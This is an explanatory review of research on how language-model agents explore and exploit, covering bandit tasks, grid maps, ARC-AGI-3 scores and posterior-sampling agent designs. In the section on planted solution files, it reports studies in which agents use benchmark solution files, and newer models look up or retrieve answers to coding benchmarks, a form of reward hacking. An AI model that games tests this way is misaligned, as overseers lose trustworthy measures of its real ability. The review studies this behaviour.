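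The other task had four arms whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds. An arm that looked poor 50 rounds ago may now be the best, so a good player has to keep going back to check. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, φ was negative even when they reasoned in writing, so they tended to avoid the arms they knew least about. More thinking raised φ in the reasoning models too, but not enough to produce effective directed exploration. The 31 people who had played the task had the lowest regret overall, though some reasoning models came close in certain conditions.

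In the simpler task, the models' choices depended on uncertainty, and written reasoning made them more dependent on it and less random. This fits better with the view that exploration happens in context than with the view that it comes from sampling.

A low β does not prove that a player's variation is mere noise, however. Ziyuan Zhang and colleagues also fitted the formula to standard algorithms. UCB got a large positive φ, as it should. Thompson sampling got a low β, and so did epsilon-greedy as its random picks became more frequent, although only Thompson sampling bases its randomness on uncertainty. Another formula they use for two arms can separate the two:

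P(arm 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂(S₁ − S₂) + w₃V / √(S₁² + S₂²))

V is the difference between the two estimates, and Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If w₃ is 1 and the other weights are zero, the formula is exactly Thompson sampling with normal posteriors. If arm 1 leads by 2 points and the arms' uncertainties are 3 and 4, arm 1 has a 66% chance of being chosen. If the uncertainties shrink to 0.6 and 0.8, the chance rises to 98%. The main comparison between people and models uses the softmax formula, so some of the models' extra randomness there could in principle be posterior sampling.

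The fit also assumes that a language model holds the beliefs a Bayesian learner would. The researchers calculated Qₖ and Sₖ from the record on that assumption, but the model's own estimates may be quite different. They describe the fitted numbers as a projection of behaviour onto a readable scale and do not claim that models think like people.

### When the names of the options mislead

An option in a bandit problem is only a number, but a language model also reads its name. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave agents three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25 and changed only the names. These were random strings, ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest"), words with positive or negative connotations, or descriptions such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". In the helpful version, the best option had the best name. In the misleading version, the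 researchers swapped the names of the best and worst options.

The table shows regret when the agent recommended clothes to a user. Always choosing the best option scores 0, always choosing the worst scores 1, and choosing at random scores 0.5.

| Player | Random strings | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | Descriptions, helpful | Descriptions, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
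| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Each option gave the same reward every time, so one try of each was enough to find the best. Trying each option once and then staying with the best scores 0.15 over ten rounds. Qwen3-32B did about as well with random strings. With misleading ranks, OLMo chose the worst option in essentially every round and never discovered that the others gave two or three times the reward.

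Austin and colleagues treat any influence of the names as a departure from proper decision-making. That seems too strict, because names usually carry information, and trusting them gave the models lower regret than UCB1 when they were accurate. An agent that is sure the option named "Highest" gives the most reward would expect to learn little from trying the others. Its mistake may then be overconfidence rather than a poor response to uncertainty. The result is equally bad for someone relying on the agent, and a few test choices would have guarded against it with little loss of reward.

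The models also tried more options when 100 was subtracted from every reward, giving averages of −25, −50 and −75, although this leaves the problem mathematically unchanged. To test the effect of the reward's sign, the researchers forced the agent to take the option with the most attractive name, returned a reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether it switched on its next turn. Qwen3-32B and OLMo switched far more often when the reward was just below zero than when it was just above. They had no basis for judging whether a reward of 0.1 was good on this scale, but apparently treated a positive number as good enough.

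The models tried slightly more options when warned that the names might be misleading. The increase was much larger when "Make sure to explore" was added. Both prompt changes usually raised regret when the names were helpful and lowered it when they were misleading, though the size of the effect varied a lot. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, also found that models were useful for suggesting which options to try when there were too many to try them all and their names had meaning. The agent uses its prior knowledge to shorten the list, but may leave out the best option.

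### Exploring a map without clues

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed all such clues. The agent moves around a grid one cell at a time. Entering a cell reveals which neighbouring cells are open and whether the cell holds a task. Tasks have codes such as YK2A for names. When the agent finds a task, it learns which other tasks it must complete first, if any, but not where they are. It has to complete tasks in a valid order until it reaches the goal, within a limited number of steps.

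Most tests of agents count only how often they succeed. Park and colleagues wanted to say of each step whether it was a failure to explore or a failure to exploit, without assuming one correct route. They call a task pending when the agent knows where it is and has met its prerequisites. At every step, the agent's situation determines where it could usefully go:

| Situation | Useful destinations | An error counts as |
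|---|---|---|
| No task is pending | Open cells it has not entered | Exploration error |
| The goal is pending | The goal | Exploitation error |
| Another task is pending and no unentered cells are known | The pending task | Exploitation error |
| Another task is pending and unentered cells are known | Either | Both |

A step is an error if it neither reaches a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. This rule alone would miss some pointless wandering. In a corridor with an unentered cell at each end, every step brings the agent closer to one of them, so the agent could walk back and forth forever without making an error.

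To catch this, the researchers keep a "stale score" that restarts whenever the agent enters a new cell or completes a task. It is the sum of three counts:

- closed loops in the path since the last progress;
- passages between two neighbouring cells beyond the second;
- visits to a cell beyond the second.

When the agent has several useful destinations, a step also counts as an error if it raises this score. An agent can go from one cell to another and back once without penalty, but the third crossing and every later one raise the score. The limit of two comes from the mathematics of exploring unknown networks, where an efficient explorer never needs to use any connection more than twice.

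Park and colleagues tested 13 models at temperature zero. The best, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded every time. Across the models, a straight line relating success to the logarithm of the exploration error explains 94.7% of the variation in success. For exploitation errors, the fit explains 0.6%.

This is strong evidence that some agents can explore systematically without random sampling. Where they go depends on which cells they have not yet seen, and nobody has told them what those cells contain. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation is less surprising, because an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found. A low exploration error also doesn't mean that the agent looked in the most informative places, because an agent that walked to a randomly chosen unentered cell each time would make no exploration errors.

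#### What the prompt and the software changed

Adding one sentence of strategy advice to the prompt greatly changed GPT-4.1's success rate. The rate was 63% with no advice, 80% with advice to prioritise exploration, 50% with advice to prioritise exploitation and 72% with advice to balance the two. The advice to explore also lowered the model's exploration error from 0.123 to 0.099.

Better record-keeping helped even more. In another experiment, the harness (the software around the model) listed the cells the agent had and had not entered and the state of every task it had found, all information the agent had already received. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93%, and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 52% to 89%. Many errors that look like a lack of interest in the unknown were therefore failures to keep track of it, as in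 Krishnamurthy and colleagues' test with the summary.

GPT-4.1 had the same success rate in these two experiments but a different starting error. The error rate depends on an agent's route, because the route determines how often the agent has to explore. Park and colleagues advise against using the figures to rank agents.

When the researchers replaced the codes with the steps of cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45% and it made fewer exploration errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate stayed at 25%. It now made almost no exploitation errors but made exploration errors more often, which suggests that the familiar subject made it more likely to rely on what it had already found.

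Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also explored differently despite their equal scores. In one example, two routes back to a known place were equally long. Gemini went through cells it had not seen, while Claude kept to familiar ones. Amayuelas and colleagues would count Gemini's choice as a sign of acting to learn. But once an agent knows how to finish, visiting new cells can't improve its result, so Claude's choice was not a mistake.

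#### Does more exploration mean more success?

The link between exploration and success is weaker in other tasks. *EconEvals* (2025) tested agents on economic problems such as buying supplies and scheduling. In four of six comparisons, the correlation between how much an agent explored and how well it scored was modest and not statistically significant. Two prompts intended to make Gemini 1.5 Pro explore more did not consistently do so.

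*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) proposes measuring the value of an agent's discoveries by the highest reward a perfect player could earn using only them. Suppose the best possible reward is 100, a perfect player could earn 70 from the agent's discoveries, and the agent earned 60. Of the 40 units the agent missed, 30 are due to poor exploration and 10 to poor exploitation. By this measure, models with stronger language and reasoning skills tended to explore better.

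Exploration can also be measured without giving agents a task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents roam three text-based environments without instructions and measured the share of checkpoints they discovered. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% on average, and training it on ordinary tasks with reinforcement learning reduced that to 18.8%.

### Games without instructions

In the grid tasks, the prompt explains the rules, and the only unknowns are the cells the agent has not yet entered. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small, handmade, turn-based games. The player receives no instructions or goal, and has to find out what each control does and what counts as winning by acting. People can solve all of the games.

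Frontier models scored under 1% at launch. Particle News lists 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6, which both solved all of Park and colleagues' grid tasks. For these models, visiting every unexplored place is evidently much easier than working out what there is to discover.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | |
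| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) and gives Claude's score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapted setup to reach 100%.

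#### How the early models went wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, compares 160 recorded games with written solutions, using coding agents whose findings staff checked by hand. The models usually identified the effects of their actions. By its fourth step in one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified a control that rotated a container, and by its sixth, another that poured paint. But it never combined the two into a plan to rotate the container and then pour paint to copy the target pattern.

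The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Breakout or Sokoban, and spent their actions testing rules that did not apply. Their exploration was purposeful but started from the wrong hypotheses, much as agents chose the wrong bandit arm when the names were misleading. Completing a level could also mislead them. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions with a false idea of what clicking did, then carried that idea into the second level and got stuck.

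Claude Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but did not commit to any. The finding about GPT-5.5 comes from a special run that drew out more explanation from the model, because the scored runs did not return its reasoning.

#### Remembering what the agent has tried

Part of the later improvement came from memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the software kept the model's reasoning between steps and condensed long histories instead of losing them. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of the paint game, while no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

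ARC Prize found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did better at the lowest setting when its reasoning was preserved than at the highest setting when it wasn't. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect score to the software. But the adapted setup lets the model keep its own conclusions and gives it no information about the games, so the score still depends on the model's ability to reach those conclusions.

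#### Fewer actions than people

Random trial and error cannot easily explain the later scores. After a preview in 2025, ARC Prize found that random search could beat some of the games, and planned to make later games harder to beat that way. The benchmark also penalises players who use many more actions than people do. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

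An agent may need few actions because it chose informative ones or because it learned a lot from each one. A player who clicks at random, sees a wheel turn and immediately understands the mechanism will also finish quickly. The score combines exploring with building a model of the game, setting a goal and planning, so it can't show how much each improved.

The model recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, these included programs to find a route, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened. An agent that does this has an explicit model of its environment and tests it. Amayuelas and colleagues found this missing in most agents.

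*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system, built for the benchmark's competition, that works in a similar way. Each agent tests its hypotheses about a game with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files, which remain available after the original observations have left the prompt. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with "no learned exploration policy" and no training on the test games.

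ARC-AGI-3 is a limited test of exploration under uncertainty because its games are deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player never has to repeat an experiment to separate a real effect from chance, which was the main difficulty with the five buttons. Success in these games does not show that an agent would avoid committing early in a noisy bandit.

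### What caused the exploration?

The results at temperature zero show that agents can explore without sampling tokens at random. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize compared levels of reasoning and types of memory, not temperatures, so those results are not direct evidence on this point.

It is hard to infer a general strategy from individual choices. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave agents 50 records of 30 rounds each and asked for only the next choice. The UCB algorithm picked the least-tried button in 46% of cases when the record came from random choices, but in only 9% when it came from UCB's own play. The same rule can therefore appear to explore a lot or a little, depending on the record it is given. Some models that failed in full games looked reasonable in this test.

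An agent may also prefer untried options because they are new, rather than because they offer information. A researcher could test this by adding an untried option and stating its exact average reward in the prompt. Trying it would teach the agent nothing useful, so an agent that explores to reduce uncertainty should choose it only if the stated reward is high, while an agent that favors novelty would try it even if the reward is low. None of the bandit and grid experiments above included such an option.

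The behaviour may come from ordinary code rather than the language model. One competition entry that ARC Prize describes contains fixed rules for where to click when exploring. The software gives priority to small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons, and it stops clicking on a type of object once several clicks have changed nothing. The agent as a whole adapts its search to what it has learned, but these rules produce part of that adaptation. Their effect is easy to check, because the team can switch off each rule and measure the difference.

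Nobody can do the same inside a commercial model without access to its network. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes the model's use of explicit symbols but complains that outsiders still know little about how it works. Editing the model's notes could reveal something about how it explores, if those notes guide its actions. A researcher could change an entry from "confirmed" to "unknown" and see whether the agent tests that rule again. If it did, the recorded gap in its knowledge would be a cause of its exploration. If it did not, the notes might be only a by-product of a decision made elsewhere in the network.

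## Whether agents use what exploration reveals

Exploration helps an agent only if the results change what it does next. Amayuelas and colleagues require this of a curious agent in their condition on updating from interaction. A benchmark that scores only the final result cannot show whether it happens, because an agent can succeed without using anything it found or fail after finding everything it needed.

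In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues use a method they call solution injection. They place a complete, correct solution where the agent is working, then record separately whether the agent finds the solution and whether it acts on it.

### Answers in plain sight

Researchers modified three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 command-line tasks; SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues; and AppWorld, where agents do everyday chores such as sending messages through simulated apps. In the first two, they added a file called solution.sh to the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, they added a "solution" command, documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

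A run counts as a discovery when the solution appears in the output of one of the agent's commands, even if only as a file name in a list. It counts as an interaction when the agent then issues a command that refers to the solution, such as one that opens or runs it. Each agent tried every task ten times. The measures discovery@k and interaction@k use the pass@k formula, with discoveries or interactions in place of successes. The table shows the rates for a single attempt.

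| Model | Terminal-Bench: found, used | SWE-Bench: found, used | AppWorld: found, used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81%, 37% | 98%, 17% | 98%, 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79%, 50% | 53%, 6% | 100%, 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 80%, 50% | 94%, 15% | 91%, 6% |

The solutions therefore helped less than they could have. They raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench and from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld.

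AppWorld's high discovery rates are weak evidence of exploration, because the prompt instructs the agent to list the available commands before it starts. Still, calling the solution command would have taken one turn, while gpt-oss-120b's successful runs on these tasks averaged about 30.

Repeated attempts helped gpt-oss-120b, which used the file at least once in ten attempts on 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks. On the remaining tasks, it saw the file in at least one attempt but never used it.

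### What raised and lowered the rate

On Terminal-Bench, more reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use a solution it had found. It did so in 18% of cases at low reasoning effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every level.

The prompt also affected how often gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solution. It did so in 23% of runs with a basic prompt, 29% when told to explore first, and 37% when told to investigate every file it discovered. The last prompt was the standard one for Terminal-Bench, so the figures in the table come from agents explicitly told to investigate what they found. Even so, gpt-oss-120b failed to investigate the solution file in more than half of the runs in which it found it.

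The same prompt raised success on the unmodified tasks from 40.0% to 44.5%. Giving agents a text-editing tool as well as the command line raised their SWE-Bench scores in every comparison, but made them less likely to use the solution. In one agent program, gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate fell from 16% to 8%, and in another from 17% to 11%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with a dedicated editor goes straight to editing instead of looking around. The tool results do not fit their conclusion that optimising for curiosity consistently improves ordinary performance.

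Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of a task, had a similar effect when the examples were narrow. A version of Command A trained on AppWorld solved 44% of AppWorld tasks in one attempt, compared with 35% for a version trained on a broader set of terminal tasks. But over ten attempts, the narrow version used the solution at least once on only 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the broader version, and it no longer solved more tasks. Both versions were trained on the shortest successful runs for each task. This may have removed the detours in which an agent looks into something unexpected, but it doesn't by itself explain the difference between the versions. Three efforts to train models to notice such things, including one that removed and restored files in the middle of a task, did not increase interaction.

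### Cheating, traps or inattention

An agent may ignore a file labelled as the solution because its developers trained it not to cheat or because it suspects a trap. To check for such reasons, the researchers had GLM-4.7 sort the runs in which the agent never used the solution, based on what the agent wrote in the three turns after seeing it.

| Reaction of gpt-oss-120b | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | AppWorld |
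|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the solution | 50.0% | 96.8% | 78.3% |
| Mentioned it but made no plan to use it | 44.6% | 0.8% | 21.0% |
| Suspected a trap | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preferred its own approach | 4.9% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Planned to use it but did not | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

This is good evidence against conscious suspicion but weaker evidence against a trained reluctance to cheat, because the judge had no category for that reluctance. The judge might have put an agent that thought "I should not look at that" in the second or fourth row. A trained habit might also not appear in the agent's reasoning.

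The file names provide a better test. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.1% of runs when the file was called solution.sh and in 37.5% when it was called README.md, a name that suggests ordinary instructions. If the name solution.sh had put the agent off, it should have opened the README more often. AppWorld, where agents ignored the solution most, had no such check.

Prompting the agent at the moment of discovery to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant raised interaction from 37% to 53%. Telling it from the start to find and run the file raised interaction to 95%, which shows that the agent could use the file. But that instruction also gives permission, so an agent that had avoided the file because it thought using it was wrong would also have started using it.

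A better control would give agents helpful information that isn't the answer, such as a note on how to work around a bug in one of the installed tools. Agents that used the note but ignored the solution would be avoiding a shortcut, while agents that ignored both would be inattentive. The experiment would also need an irrelevant file that looks similar, because some agents open every file they see. Without that file, nobody can tell how much of the 37% was a response to the solution's relevance.

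Models differ in how often they take shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On one set of real software issues, NIST, the US standards agency, found only two cases in which a 2025 model had looked up a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. Newer models seem far more likely to look up answers. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Gui found that nearly every frontier model tested tried to recover the answer to hard problems, and the coding-tool company Cursor found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved most of its successful fixes on another benchmark.

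A general reluctance to cheat is therefore an unlikely explanation for these newer models. However, they were searching for an answer, whereas the agents in the injection study came across one without looking for it. A model could be good at searching for an answer but poor at using one it wasn't looking for.

### Ignored evidence that is not an answer key

Agents also overlook findings they could use without cheating. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a chemistry task in which an agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting the list. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes a related fault called "belief inertia", in which agents that act in physical or simulated spaces stick to their expectations about what an action does, even after observing a different result.

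Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs from older public collections. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the agent's mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures do not give the rate for agents in general, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered.

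An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the results the agent sees and checking whether its choices get worse. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had agents look for genes that affect a cell in a chosen way. The agents picked 128 genes from more than 18,000 in each of five rounds. After each round, some agents saw the true results, while others saw shuffled results, in which a gene's score might belong to a different gene.

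Shuffling the experimental results made no difference. Across five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 265 relevant genes in total with true results and 270 with shuffled ones. On one dataset it found about 59 with true results, compared with about 23 expected from random picks, so its prior knowledge was useful, but the experiments added nothing to it. The results did contain usable information, because standard statistical methods that used the smaller models' internal representations of the genes usually found more genes than those models did.

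Later work contradicts this as a general claim. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) ran 800 experiments on a similar task and found that an agent that could see the results made 53.4% more discoveries than one using only prior knowledge. Karim and Keon (2026) note in *Explore or Confirm?* that shuffling the results removed this gain, as would be expected if the agent was using them.

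### Testing the use of data separately

Harris and Slivkins test how well a model uses data by leaving it nothing to explore. In their simplest task, the model is given the rewards of all five buttons in every past round and has to name the button with the highest average reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose the wrong button, and they erred more often when the record was long or the top two averages were close. GPT-5-mini was right every time.

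A poor score in a bandit can therefore come from misusing what exploration revealed, as well as from failing to explore. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 in 60% of pulls and four others do so in 40%, over 1,000 rounds. A player who tries every arm 20 times has an average regret of 16 after those 100 rounds. If the player then misreads the record and settles on a worse arm, the remaining 900 rounds bring the regret to 196. A player who settles on a worse arm at the start and never explores has a regret of 200. The two scores are almost the same, but better exploration would not help the first player, whose mistake was in reading the results.

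Misreading the record of results may partly explain why GPT-4 did better with a summary in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, since the arithmetic was already done in the summary. It cannot explain why GPT-4 left some buttons untried, because there were no results from those buttons to misread.

Stronger models still had trouble with contextual bandits, where the best arm depends on the situation. In one task, the model read a description of a room and chose among five actions, such as petting the animal or eating the food. Linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the room's features to past rewards, picked the best action about 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 did worse in every set-up, even though the true rewards were not a weighted sum of those features.

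A film-recommendation task suggests why. Linear regression scored 4.06 out of a possible 5. GPT-5.2 scored 3.46 when it read all 200 past rounds, but 3.83 when it read only the ten with the most similar users. GPT-5-nano rose from 2.73 to 3.86 with the same change. Both models did better with a twentieth of the data, so they were using the full record badly. An agent that can write code could run the regression itself, but Harris and Slivkins could not give the GPT-5 models a code interpreter. On a small numerical task, GPT-4 did better than GPT-5.2 when it had a code interpreter.

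### Proposing what to try

The models did better at suggesting options. Harris and Slivkins had a model choose a short list from a very large set, then ran the UCB1 algorithm on the list for 1,000 rounds. For lists of ten films from a set of 1,682, the average reward per round was 0.74 for Mistral-7B's list, 0.67 for Qwen2.5's and 0.57 for a random list. In another task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a scientific paper and proposed titles, and each title's reward was its similarity to the real one. Its proposals scored far higher than titles that a standard text-matching method picked from other papers.

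This is exploration only in a loose sense. The model wrote its list before seeing any reward, so the list reflects prior knowledge, and UCB1 did the epistemic exploration afterwards. In the title task, GPT-4o's first guess alone scored nearly as well as five proposals. Token sampling contributed little, since lists written all at once at temperature 0 did about as well as lists built one item at a time at temperature 1.

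*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) divided the work the same way in gene experiments. A language model chose the genes for the first three of ten rounds, and a network trained on 1,349 past experiments took over. The combination found more relevant genes than language models or the trained network did alone. In one example, the network's fourth batch of 100 genes contained eleven relevant ones when the researchers gave it the earlier results and seven when they withheld them.

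### Opposite faults with the same score

Karim and Keon tested newer models on a simulated search for a good protein variant. The agent gets 60 noisy measurements, which it can use to test new candidates or remeasure old ones, and then names its final pick. Because the researchers know every true value, they can split the pick's shortfall into value the agent never found (exploration loss) and value it measured but did not pick (selection loss). *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* uses a similar split.

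The table shows results on an artificial landscape where the best possible value is 8.76. In each round, the simple rule re-measures its leading candidate once and otherwise tries that candidate's neighbours. The researchers chose the rule's number of repeats after seeing the results, which favours the rule somewhat.

| Player | Share of repeat measurements | Value of final pick | Larger loss than the simple rule in |
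|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | exploration |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | exploration |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | exploration |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | exploration |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | selection |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost equally good final picks. Claude measured too few candidates but chose well among them. Gemini searched about as widely as the simple rule, then often chose a candidate with one lucky reading.

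Repeating a measurement can be epistemic exploration if the first reading left the value uncertain, but this does not explain the behavior of the three models that repeated most. When the researchers removed the noise, so that a repeat could provide no new information, these models still spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats.

A running summary of the readings barely changed this, although a summary had helped GPT-4 with the five buttons. A list of ten untried candidates did change it, and on real protein data the list greatly improved the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. These models had run out of ideas for what to test. Harris and Slivkins found models good at supplying such ideas, but their tasks involved film titles and abstracts, whose meanings a model can draw on. Here the candidates were strings of four letters, and the researchers had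 scrambled the names of the real proteins to prevent recall.

Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reasoned for over 16,000 tokens before a single round, yet it still based its final pick on one reading in 78% of its runs on the artificial landscape. Replacing its last round with repeat measurements of its leading candidates recovered only about a quarter of the selection loss, because by then it had four measurements left and dozens of candidates with one reading each.

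## Adding an explicit exploration rule around the model

Builders who do not trust a language model to explore by itself can have a separate procedure choose what to try, without changing the model's weights. The model then does smaller jobs, such as recording what the agent believes or predicting a result, and the procedure uses its output to choose actions. The table-completing algorithm of Cai and colleagues works this way. Such a procedure can respond to the agent's ignorance only if some part of the system measures that ignorance, and the methods differ most in how they measure it.

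### Beliefs written in English

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) build an agent around posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps. The agent draws one hypothesis per episode and revises its posterior only when the episode ends, like the diver who keeps one hypothesis about the chest for a whole dive.

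In its exact form, PSRL suits environments small enough to list in a table. There it has strong regret guarantees, and in the simulations of *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) it beat an optimistic rule related to UCB in every environment. To use it in tasks described in words, Arumugam and Griffiths replace the exact calculations with three kinds of model call:

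1. The sampling call reads a text that describes what the agent knows and does not know, and writes one hypothesis that fits it.
2. The action call reads the hypothesis and the current situation, and picks the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true. The agent makes this call at every step.
3. The update call reads the old text and the record of the finished episode, and writes a new text.

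None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore. The agent's uncertainty estimate is whatever the text leaves unspecified, and a designer can shape it through the wording. In a bandit task, describing each arm's prior as "Beta(1, 1)" was enough to make the model keep counts of rewards.

### Opening a lock

One of their tests is a combination lock with three different digits, so there are 720 possible codes. The agent has eight attempts. After each digit, it learns whether that digit is in the right place, belongs elsewhere in the code, or is absent.

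Suppose the code is 4-7-1. At first the text describes all 720 codes as equally likely, and the sampling call happens to output 4-1-9. The action call enters these digits one at a time. The feedback is that 4 is in the right place, 1 belongs elsewhere and 9 is absent. The update call then records that the code starts with 4, ends with 1 and does not contain 9. Seven codes remain, one for each possible middle digit.

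The next hypothesis has to be one of those seven. If the model makes no mistakes, each further attempt either opens the lock or rules out one digit, so opening it takes four more attempts on average and seven at most. Each attempt takes five model calls: one to draw the hypothesis, three to enter digits and one to update the text.

Random sampling is hardly necessary here. A sampling call that always wrote the lowest code consistent with the text would also need four more attempts on average, because each failure permanently removes a hypothesis. The exploration comes from the record of what remains possible, so the agent is vulnerable to mistakes in that record. If the update call wrongly wrote that 7 was absent, later hypotheses would leave it out, and the prompt forbids the model to discard earlier knowledge.

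Arumugam and Griffiths compared their posterior-sampling agent with three others. Reflexion writes itself advice after each episode. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) puts past episodes in the prompt and can leave some out at random to vary its behaviour. In-context policy iteration uses the model to simulate the results of actions and picks the action with the best simulated value. Their agent had the lowest regret of the four, both on the lock and in a version of the word game Wordle.

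The policy-iteration agent never saw a reward and ended up acting at random. ICRL did worse on the lock when it left out more episodes, as one would expect from undirected randomness. Reflexion's early advice was to try untested digits, but it included no plan for doing so. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 helped all the agents tested with it, but the best competitor with R1 was still not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

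On the lock, the posterior-sampling agent used more tokens than Reflexion or ICRL, probably because GPT-4o tended to write out every remaining code. Its regret was still lower when Arumugam and Griffiths cut it off at the same number of tokens. In Wordle, where such a list would be far too long, it used about as many tokens as Reflexion.

### When the draws are too narrow

In a bandit, one result does not eliminate a hypothesis, so the spread of the draws matters. Arumugam and Griffiths used the five-button bandit from Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Suppose a button has given a reward on two of three presses. Its posterior is Beta(3, 2), which has a mean of 0.6. Correct draws from this posterior fall below 0.4 or above 0.8 in 36% of cases. If the model instead nearly always writes a number close to 0.6, Thompson sampling turns into greedy choice.

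When the sampling call's temperature was 1 or below, the agent favoured the button with the most successes so far in many runs. At 1.2, it explored more like exact Thompson sampling and had less regret over 100 rounds, although it played only 20 runs.

Token randomness contributes to exploration in this design because each sampled text is a hypothesis about the environment, and the spread of these hypotheses should shrink as evidence accumulates. But there is no guarantee that a given temperature produces the right spread, and 1.2 was only the best of four settings on one task. When the beliefs follow a standard distribution, a line of ordinary code can sample from it exactly without a model call.

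### Why random dynamics are harder

The method did much worse in RiverSwim, a standard test in which an agent swims along a row of locations. Swimming with the current always succeeds, but swimming against it succeeds 35% of the time and carries the agent backwards 5% of the time. The agent gets a reward of 0.005 at the downstream end and 1 at the upstream end.

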